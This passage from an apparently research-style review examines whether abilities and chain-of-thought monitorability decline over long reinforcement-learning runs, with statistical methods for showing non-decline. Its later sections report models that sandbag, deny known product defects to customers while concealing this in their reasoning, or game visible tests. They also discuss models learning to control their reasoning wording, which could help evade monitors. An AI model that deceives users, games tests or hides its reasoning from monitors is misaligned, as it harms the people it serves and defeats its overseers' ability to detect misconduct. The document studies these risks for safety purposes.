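Run length alone does not explain the disagreement. In the two shorter runs, pass@256 fell as training continued, and the NVIDIA models still lost more solvable problems than they gained after much more training. If the short runs had merely stopped before the model learned anything new, longer training should have increased the range of problems it could solve. But long training does not always cause a quick decline. In the trillion-parameter run, pass@1024 rose or held steady for as long as the team measured it.

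The model's prior ability probably matters more. The DeepSeek, Qwen and NVIDIA runs all began with models already trained extensively in mathematics or reasoning, and most of the tests were in mathematics. In the NVIDIA comparison, new problems made up 3.6% of the second version's successes outside mathematics and 0.7% in mathematics. The late jump in DELTA, on puzzles in an invented language, is hard to describe as mere sharpening. It is therefore too strong to claim that reinforcement learning never widens the range of problems a model can solve, although it often narrows that range on familiar mathematics.

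The number of attempts also affects what the test measures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Wu and colleagues note that checkers often look only at the final answer, so a few flawed solutions that reach the right answer by luck can change the result at large k. Part of the lost "reach" may therefore come from less varied guessing.

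Answers did become less varied during training. In 32 attempts by the NVIDIA model, the average entropy of the final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to going from 3.7 equally common answers to 1.9. Over the same training, the average entropy of each token rose from 0.44 to 0.52. Many training logs track only token entropy, and from that alone the model would have seemed to be becoming more varied.

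### Abilities that come and go

Temporary gains are easy to miss because researchers often compare only the first and last checkpoints. In the standard run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 134 of the 265 initially unsolved problems counted as solved at one or more of six checkpoints, but only 38 did at the end. Much of this change is luck, but a single lucky answer is a less likely explanation for the 68 problems that stayed solved for at least two checkpoints in a row.

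A much longer record comes from Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model with public checkpoints from its original training on text. Howe measured its induction heads, the circuits that continue a repeated pattern. Their score rose to 0.93 by about 2 billion tokens of training, then fell to 0.36 by 67 billion. A study that ended soon after the rise could have reported a stable ability. Detecting the decline would have required following the model for about 30 times as long.

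The score measures only the attention head that shows the pattern most clearly, so it could drop because the model had spread the work over several heads. Only a test of the model's behaviour would show how much ability it lost. The result also comes from one run of one small model, so it shows that such a decline can happen but not how often.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, saw a similar rise and decline in a 30-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They trained it for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100. With ordinary RLVR, many of the 15 test scores improved early and then flattened or fell. When a rubric also gave credit for details such as correctly reading a value from a picture, the scores usually held up for longer. This suggests that rewarding only the final answer, and not just training for more steps,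 contributed to the decline.

The main results hide this pattern because Yu and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average over the 15 tests. For one training set, that average rose from 73.5 to 76.4 under ordinary RLVR. Even at this checkpoint, the score on MathVision, a test of mathematics with images, fell from 63.1 to 61.4, and the score on a counting test fell from 88.7 to 87.3. Choosing the checkpoint by its test scores also inflates the reported average. If ten checkpoints are equally good and noise gives their averages a standard deviation of half a point, the best will score about 0.8 points too high on average. Both methods' checkpoints were chosen this way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone.

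### When a collapse is only apparent

A score can fall sharply even though the model could still do the task under slightly different conditions. When Liu and colleagues extended the first of their eight runs, the score on Codeforces, a programming test, dropped suddenly. Their training penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. The score recovered after they replaced that copy with a more recent one and cleared the optimizer's record of past updates.

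The recovery suggests that the drop came from the state of the training process rather than a limit of the model. But if the run restarted from a checkpoint saved before the drop, the reset avoided the loss rather than reversed it. A similar reset might have helped in the run where Dang and Ngo saw scores fall after step 200.

In a later run, the NVIDIA model's responses suddenly grew longer, mainly because the model repeated its answer and failed to stop. Penalizing responses that did not end properly corrected this. Tang and colleagues had a related problem when their reward did not require the model to stop after its answer. The model added endless garbled text, and the reward stopped improving. Reading a few responses would show that the model has trouble ending its answers, which researchers could not tell from a falling score alone.

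A collapse can also be confined to the training problems. A model that has seen the same problems many times may remember the answers and stop writing out the working. Its responses to those prompts would shrink to a few tokens, and the model would appear from the training log to have lost the ability to reason step by step. If it still works through new problems at normal length, the ability is intact. Researchers need to measure response length and accuracy on held-out problems before they report a collapse.

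Results on training problems can also overstate improvement. After step 35 in the standard run by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on the held-out MATH-500 stayed at about 72%.

Some real collapses come late. Tang and colleagues compared ways to correct the mismatch between rollout and training software, using a model with 104 billion parameters. With the basic method, the reward crashed within about 800 steps. With an existing remedy called IcePop, training failed at about step 2,700, so the run would have seemed stable to anyone who watched only the first 2,000 steps.

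## What would show that an ability has not declined?

After 120 steps, the DeepSeek model that Wu and colleagues trained had a net loss of ten olympiad problems, which was not statistically significant. A study that stopped there might have reported no decline. But the 95% confidence interval for the change in pass@256 ran from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.3, so it included both almost no change and a loss that many developers would care about. By step 300, the loss was 8 points.

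Medical researchers have made the same mistake for decades. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference its investigators considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. (The flatness test that Terry and colleagues disowned has the same flaw.)

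### Fixing a margin first

Drug regulators need positive evidence that two products perform alike, and the standard method for getting it also works for two checkpoints. Researchers first choose a margin M, the largest change that would still count as no meaningful change. They then test whether the data rule out both a decline of M or more and a gain of M or more. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, explains that this is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −M and M. The interval is 90% because each direction is tested separately at the 5% level.

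At the time, many researchers instead declared two drugs equivalent if the difference between them was not significant and the study had an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference of size M. Schuirmann gives an example with a margin of 20 and an observed difference of 10. Under the old rule, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the same difference becomes significant when the study is more precise.

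For the claim that nothing degraded, only losses matter. This is a non-inferiority test. If d is the later score minus the earlier one, and SE is the standard error of d, the ability passes when

d − z × SE > −M.

With z = 1.645, the chance of passing a model that has really lost M points is 5%. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), uses the stricter 95% interval, for which z is 1.96. With a margin of 3 points, Wu and colleagues' model at step 120 would narrowly pass with z = 1.645 and narrowly fail with z = 1.96. Researchers who choose the margin or interval after seeing the data can therefore get the answer they prefer.

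The FDA usually bases the margin on the share of a known benefit that a new drug must preserve. Similarly, if training raised a score from 50% to 60% and the developer wants to keep at least half of that gain, M is 5 points. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. This is practical, but it allows a wide margin when the test set is small.

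A change can also be statistically significant and still small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) tested 12 models for equivalence between their scores on English and Korean puzzles, allowing a difference of up to 10 points. All 12 passed, although four showed a statistically significant difference, of at most 4.8 points.

Machine learning papers rarely state a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) checked 16 published claims that a model still performed as well after compression. None had a numerical margin that was set in advance. Lakens found similar habits in psychology.

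The margin determines how many problems the test needs. If two checkpoints disagree on a share p_d of the problems, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model when the number of problems is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p_d / M².

Singh found a median disagreement of 12% across 1,707 comparisons. At that rate, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 problems, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. Singh offers these counts for two-sided equivalence, but by Lakens's formula, two-sided equivalence requires about 39% more problems. At 12% disagreement, a set of 500 problems supports a margin of about 4 points, and the 40 problems of AMC23 support a margin of about 14 points.

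### Noise from the test and from the training run

Reasoning models give different answers each time, so even an unchanged checkpoint will not repeat its score. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC23. Dang and Ngo's models were among those tested, and the drop in their AMC23 score from 63% to just under 60% is well within that range. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small.

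Repeating the evaluation does not measure variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different training seeds, and the scores differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe. A narrow interval from one run can show that an ability did not decline across that run's checkpoints, but showing that the recipe preserves the ability requires several runs.

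### The smallest decline a run can reveal

With more than two checkpoints, researchers can fit a straight line to the scores and test its slope. Suppose there are m equally spaced checkpoints over a window of T steps, and each score has independent noise with standard deviation s. The standard error of a fitted slope is s divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the checkpoints from the middle of the window. For the positions 0, 1, …, m − 1, that sum is m(m² − 1)/12. Multiplying by the squared spacing, (T/(m − 1))², gives

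SE(slope) = s / (T × √(m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1)))).

A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of finding a slope that is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero.

For a model with 60% accuracy, tested on 1,000 fresh problems at each of 10 checkpoints, s = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) = 0.0155, or 1.55 points. The square root in the formula is about 1.01, so the standard error of the total change over the window is 1.53 points, and the smallest decline the test would reliably detect is 4.3 points. If s has to be estimated from the scatter of the ten scores, the smallest detectable decline is closer to 5 points.

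The 90% interval for the total change extends 2.5 points on each side of the estimate. Even if all ten scores were identical, this run could not show that the ability had changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

Longer windows help a great deal. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the same test gives these limits:

| Checkpoints | Window | Smallest detectable decline per 100 steps | Total over the window |
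|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 steps | 2.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 450 steps | 0.96 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 950 steps | 0.34 points | 3.2 points |
| 40 | 1,950 steps | 0.12 points | 2.3 points |

Doubling the number of checkpoints at a fixed spacing roughly doubles the window and cuts the standard error of the slope by a factor of about 2.8. The longer window contributes a factor of 2, and the extra measurements contribute a factor of √2.

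The formula assumes that errors at neighbouring checkpoints are unrelated. If the model itself drifts up and down over hundreds of steps, the true uncertainty is larger, and adding test problems will not reduce it.

### Using the same problems again

Most researchers test every checkpoint on the same problems, which removes some of the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of problems and a part from the model's random answers. With n problems and K answers to each, it is

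(variance between problems + variance of single answers / K) / n.

When every checkpoint is tested on the same problems, a hard set lowers every score equally, so the choice of problems does not affect the slope. Sampling more answers per problem reduces the error from random variation in the model's answers.

In the example, the total variance per answer is 0.24. Suppose that 0.08 of this comes from differences between problems and 0.16 from random answers. The smallest detectable decline over the ten checkpoints is then:

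| | One answer per problem | Eight answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh problems at each checkpoint | 4.3 points | 2.8 points |
| The same problems throughout | 3.5 points | 1.2 points |

The 1.2-point limit applies only to those 1,000 problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve on reused problems shows only the noise from randomness in the model's answers. Scores on another set of problems might have declined more or less. If the true change varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points, this adds a standard error of 20/√1,000 = 0.63 points, and the limit for the ability in general rises to about 2.2 points. Testing more problems reduces this extra error, but collecting more answers per problem or testing more checkpoints does not.

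### Dips between checkpoints

A straight line through the checkpoint scores is a poor way to find a temporary loss. If an ability disappears for w steps, a checkpoint is certain to fall in that period only if checkpoints are at most w steps apart. If they are farther apart and the timing of the loss is random, the chance is w divided by the spacing. Dang and Ngo saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so a 20-step loss would have a 40% chance of containing one.

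*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) found that networks often lose much of their performance on old tasks when they start training on a new one, then recover it, a pattern it called the stability gap. According to *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023), researchers had largely missed this gap because they usually tested only after training on the new task had converged.

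Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for temporary drops in performance after a switch to a new task. They trained networks on three versions of a pole-balancing task, introduced one after another, and tested every version after every 15 moves early in each stage. With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier version fell sharply after at least one switch and then recovered partly or fully, even though the networks kept practising the earlier versions. The networks were tiny, and it is uncertain how often language models behave this way, but it would make sense to save checkpoints more often just after the training data changes.

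Even if a checkpoint falls inside the dip, the drop must be large enough to distinguish from noise. In the example with 1,000 fresh problems, a test that corrects for checking ten places would reliably detect only dips of about 6 points or more. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints makes a brief dip harder to detect, since a 10-point dip at one checkpoint lowers an average of five by only 2 points. Averaging does help detect lasting differences. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 programming problems, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference from 1.7 to 3.5.

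### Looking repeatedly and choosing where to stop

Researchers usually monitor a run while it is in progress. If they test the slope after 10, 20, 40 and 80 checkpoints, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is nearly 18% even when the ability never changes. Half of the checkpoints in each later test are new, so a false alarm can appear that the earlier tests did not produce.

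A team that repeatedly tests for non-inferiority at the 5% level and stops at the first pass has more than a 5% chance of approving a model that has lost M points. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With four tests, each runs at 1.25%, and the smallest detectable decline grows by about a fifth.

Choosing the end of the window after seeing the curve causes a bigger problem. In the ten-checkpoint example, luck alone would put the best score about 2.4 points too high on average. A team that ends its record there will report a gain and leave out any later decline. The next score would probably be lower even if the model had not changed.

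To measure the trend in an ability, researchers need an end point fixed in advance, or at least all the scores after the peak. The best checkpoint is a reasonable choice for release, but its score is inflated because it was picked for scoring highest. A fresh test of that checkpoint corrects the inflation but cannot show what happened later in training.

### Losses that an average hides

If seven benchmarks each rise by 1 point and an eighth falls by 7, the average stays the same. A claim that nothing degraded therefore requires every benchmark to pass its own non-inferiority test. Requiring every pass does not make it more likely that a degraded model is approved, since one real loss should be enough to block the claim, but it does make it harder to show that a stable model is stable. If each of eight independent tests has an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the model will pass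 all eight only 17% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all eight, each test needs about a 97% chance of passing it.

Gains can also offset losses within one benchmark. In one of Singh's comparisons, two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 arithmetic problems, but 9.1% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) counts these two kinds of change separately, as Wu and colleagues did. But *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) notes that answers often flip even when nobody has altered the model, so these counts need to be compared with the counts from two evaluations of the same checkpoint.

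*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) includes that comparison and adds a test with known damage. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers, and measured how often it turned down chances to gain unneeded resources or influence. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. With 75% harmful data, the model scored 1.2 points below one trained only on correct advice, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. That result would pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, but the model had written out its reasoning before answering, and the same weights scored 30 points lower with reasoning switched off.

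The first test was precise enough but missed the change because it did not appear under those test conditions. The FDA calls a trial's ability to reveal a difference assay sensitivity. Without it, even a very small measured difference is little evidence that nothing changed. A benchmark on which the model always scores zero cannot reveal a decline because the score cannot fall. Running the test on a deliberately damaged checkpoint would show whether the test can detect the kind of loss in question.

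### Stable so far

Passing all these tests establishes stability only between the first and last checkpoints. In the example with ten checkpoints, even a perfectly level fitted line is compatible with a change of up to 2.5 points in either direction over the window. If the same linear trend continued over a period five times as long, the change could be up to 12.6 points in either direction.

Even that range holds only if the trend stays linear. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, one run collapsed at about step 2,700, and no slope fitted to its first 2,000 steps could have ruled that out. Longer runs of the same recipe are better evidence about later steps. If none of them collapsed, the bound for runs with no event gives an upper limit on how often such a collapse occurs within the steps they covered.

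## Does written reasoning stay readable to monitors as reinforcement learning continues?

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and some developers have a second model, called a monitor, read it for signs of misbehaviour such as cheating on a test. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict the model's behaviour from what the monitor can read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning at the scale the company then used "does not materially degrade" monitorability. If a longer run does degrade it, the monitor could keep finding nothing while the model misbehaves.

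The worry is older than the measurement. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons why the text is informative at all. On hard tasks a model needs it as working memory, because a transformer can carry out only so many steps in a row without writing something down. On easier tasks the model may write out its reasoning merely from habit. Earlier training methods relied on text that people had written or judged, which kept models close to ordinary language. Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewards only the answer, so nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning legible, and Korbak and colleagues feared that it would drift as developers scaled up this training. (Some of it did in Dang and Ngo's runs.)

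They recommend that developers consider going back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training, which requires measuring monitorability throughout the run.

### How to score a monitor

OpenAI built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer.
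- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether a program games its tests.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it does not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

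Intervention evaluations need a correction, because a model may give the hinted answer without any influence from the hint. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, estimate the share of hinted answers that the hint accounts for as

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁,

where p₁ is the rate of hinted answers with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. If the hint raises the rate from 10% to 50%, it accounts for 80% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of them has therefore caught 0.60/0.80 = 75% of the real cases. If it also leaves 90% of the other answers alone, it scores 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.68.

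### OpenAI's two long runs

OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its largest reinforcement learning runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1. Average monitorability across the evaluations rose in the first steps and changed little afterwards. The published summary does not report the number of steps or checkpoints, or define how large a drop would count as a material decline.

OpenAI notes that these are only two data points and that much larger runs might behave differently. By the earlier bound for clean runs, two runs without a decline still allow a chance of up to 78% that the next such run would show one, and this limit is higher if the two runs are not independent. The evidence therefore supports a statement about the average in those two runs, and "at current frontier scales" goes somewhat beyond it.

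The average also hides a decline on some tasks that the model could do with little reasoning. On these tasks, the full paper shows the chain of thought getting shorter and monitorability falling over training. One example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a hint in the prompt that gives away the answer. OpenAI found that models that think for longer are generally easier to monitor, so a fall in monitorability is roughly what one would expect when the chain of thought gets shorter.

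On tasks that need little reasoning, monitoring depends on the model's habit of thinking aloud. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most severe harms to require extended reasoning, but they say some dangerous actions may not. A developer would therefore need a separate test for tasks that need little reasoning.

Another apparent decline turned out to be a measurement error. Late in one large run, the g-mean² score dropped on OpenAI's evaluation of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The prompt in this evaluation gives the model a reason to answer wrongly, and the monitor has to detect from the model's reasoning that it did so for that reason.

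Guan and colleagues traced the drop to noise. For each problem, they had sampled 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without, and had kept the problem if the target behaviour was more common with the intervention. If the intervention does nothing, about half of the problems can pass this filter by luck. By late in training the intervention had almost no effect, so a growing share of the sandbagging that the monitor appeared to miss had not taken place.

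OpenAI's new method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether a problem counts and the rest to compute its score. A problem counts only if its effect exceeds 1.96 standard errors. With 18 answers in each condition and wrong-answer rates around 20%, that requires a difference of roughly 26 percentage points. OpenAI does not report a score when fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, which was the case from about step 600.

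There is no longer evidence of a decline, but there is no evidence of stability either. The observation window for the monitorability of sandbagging effectively closed around step 600, although training continued. The model may have become less willing to sandbag, which would be good news, but this test cannot show how visible its sandbagging would have been.

### More checkpoints on smaller models

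In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two open models, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, for 800 steps each on several choices of data. Each step used 128 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, so a full run used about 1.6 million rollouts. The reward depended only on the correctness and format of the answer.

The table gives the changes in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, programming and general knowledge.

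| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, programming, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same without instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |

Reinforcement learning improved monitorability over the first 300 steps regardless of the training data. Most of the improvement was over by then, though, and with training on mathematics alone, later scores were below the early peak. A study that ended at step 300 would have reported only the improvement.

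The early gain is also inflated by selection, since it is the best score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score. Xiong and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a fast rise followed by stagnation or a slight decline. Some declines were larger, such as when training on science made the Qwen model significantly less monitorable on programming questions and on the sandbagging test.

They report no repeat runs with other seeds, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) gives some idea of how much seeds can matter. It measured how far the probability of a model's final answer fell when a different chain of thought replaced the original. Across four RLVR runs of a Gemma model with different seeds, the average fall ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. g-mean² is a different measure, but if it varies half as much between seeds, a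 late change of 0.03 or −0.04 could easily be chance.

The early rise in monitorability may not be real. Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability usually rose as the entropy of the model's text fell and as the model attended more to the prompt. Their tests put the hint in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt might mention the hint more often even if its reasoning has no more influence on its answer than before. They call this a possible "false sense of monitorability".

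To check, they changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and tested whether the answer changed to match. On the Qwen model, this second measure agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks, so the rise is probably genuine for that model. The agreement was less consistent on the DeepSeek model.

Xiong and colleagues also trained the DeepSeek model on mathematics problems for 400 steps with different limits on answer length. Average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. On programming tests, it was 0.47 with the shorter limit and 0.30 with the longer one. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that longer thinking helps monitors, because OpenAI varied how long models thought after training.

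Xiong and colleagues suspect that long limits encourage diffuse reasoning. The longer limit may instead only delay the gain in monitorability, and 400 steps are too few to rule this out. In Khatri and colleagues' runs, a longer limit slowed early accuracy gains but raised the final accuracy, and monitorability may behave similarly.

The same doubt applies to their comparison of easy and hard problems. After 400 steps on hard problems, average g-mean² was 0.21, compared with 0.36 on a mixture. Correct answers were rarer on the hard problems, so the model trained on them may have been at an earlier stage of learning.

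Much longer training does not necessarily undo the rise. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested the Olmo 3 models at successive stages of training and measured how much a model's explanations help a second model predict the first model's behaviour, as a share of the largest possible improvement. If the second model is right 60% of the time without the explanations and 74% with them, the share is 14/40, or 35%. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the share was highest, at 34.3%, after Ai2 gave it three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. This result comes from one run of one model family, tested only at the end of each stage, so the tests would have missed a temporary dip.

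### When training shortens the reasoning

Developers can partly predict from the reward which way monitorability will change. When training rewards some feature of the reasoning text as well as the final answer, monitorability should hold up if text with that feature can still honestly describe the work behind a good answer, and fall if it can't. In general, stronger pressure on the reasoning text can make it less informative.

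Sorting rewards this way is useful before a run begins, but it does not predict when monitorability will change. A monitor score that is still level at step 500 does not show that a conflicting reward is harmless. Compatible rewards do not guarantee stability either, since the Qwen model trained on science lost monitorability on some tests when rewarded only for correctness and format.

A length penalty can quickly produce a measurable decline in monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to give shorter answers. They had another model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on how completely it covered the reasoning and on how legible it was, then combined the two ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, the average combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after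 200. Each step used 16 rollouts, so the 200 steps took 3,200 rollouts, fewer than Xiong and colleagues used in two steps. The average fell nearly as much in the second hundred steps as in the first, so there is no sign that the decline had finished.

(Monitorability was not all that this model lost. Its accuracy on AIME fell from 78% to 59%.)

The change in the length of a model's reasoning is a poor guide to how useful that reasoning remains to monitors. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared models before and after training for shorter reasoning in 15 settings. In most of them, the chain of thought became less useful for predicting the model's behaviour. This change correlated at 0.46 with the change in length and at 0.87 with the change in how consistently the model behaved. On some tasks, both consistency and predictability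 improved. A developer who logs only the number of tokens would misjudge many of these cases.

Reasoning can also disappear while the usual scores still look good. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict which research ideas would succeed. Partway through reinforcement learning, its reasoning became incoherent, and then the model stopped writing any. It still earned the reward for correct format and kept most of its accuracy. Two other runs, which began with supervised training on written reasoning, stayed coherent. The collapse therefore depended on the starting point as well as on the amount of reinforcement learning.

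### Can further training restore it?

Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair models whose reasoning had become uninformative. Their method samples several chains of thought for one prompt and rewards each by how much it says about the output that followed:

reward = [ln P(output after its own reasoning) − ln(average P(output) over all the sampled reasonings)] / length of the output.

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of three others. The average across all four is 0.3, and the reward is ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. Another term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, to keep it from earning the reward by giving its words new, private meanings.

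In one experiment, the researchers started with a version of GPT-OSS-120B that often denied known product defects to customers and seldom revealed the denial in its reasoning. They trained it for 700 steps of 64 rollouts each and tested it every 100 steps. The figures are averages over independent runs, with standard errors.

| Step | Known defects denied | Denials that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|
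| 0 | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 54.2 ± 2.1% | 42.3 ± 2.5% |
| 300 | 35.3 ± 11.2% | 64.0 ± 1.8% |
| 500 | 14.1 ± 3.6% | 85.0 ± 0.5% |
| 700 | 24.5 ± 11.2% | 93.1 ± 1.6% |

After 100 steps the method had shown almost no effect, and a team with a smaller budget might have stopped there and concluded that it does not work. By step 700 the monitor caught more than nine in ten of the remaining denials. Denials were rarest at step 500 and then became more common again, though the runs differed so much by step 700 that the increase may be chance. Stopping at step 500 would have made the model look more honest and the monitor slightly worse than at step 700.

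The effect was smaller in a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to write programs that passed only the visible tests, without revealing this in its reasoning. After 3,000 steps, the monitor caught an average of 37% of these programs across five seeds, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty term, the monitor caught an average of 55% across three seeds, but false alarms averaged 20%.

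Anwar and colleagues report that, for the model with shortened reasoning, two runs recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. The size of this recovery is uncertain because another table in the paper lists an average rating of 3.47 for the repaired model, slightly below its 3.48 before the repair. The two sets of ratings therefore probably come from different evaluations.

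*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) rewarded models based on both a fixed monitor's judgement and the correctness of the answer. Training lasted one pass over the data. In each reported configuration, the last checkpoint had the highest validation reward, so these runs ended before any peak or decline could show.

All of this is good evidence that some lost monitorability can be recovered. But a developer may well want to resume ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, and Anwar and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the recovery would last.

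### From one run to the next model

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths, so shorter output cannot fully explain it.

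This does not refute the 2025 result, because OpenAI compared checkpoints within two runs, whereas Astra and Sol are finished models that differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning. But a forecast for later models based on the 2025 result would have been wrong within a year.

OpenAI attributes the drop to greater capability, not to pressure on the reasoning text or changes in architecture. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the drop but argues that it is too large to fit the existing trend. Scores from checkpoints throughout Astra's training would help narrow down the cause. If monitorability was already low when reinforcement learning began, the cause lies earlier in training. If it fell during reinforcement learning, the fears of 2025 look better founded.

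A related trend has already reversed. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models became less able to control the wording of their reasoning on request with additional post-training. This ability could help a model evade a monitor. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that the ability instead increased during Astra's training, and that Astra controlled its wording as requested in 60.9% of reasoning texts of around 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol.
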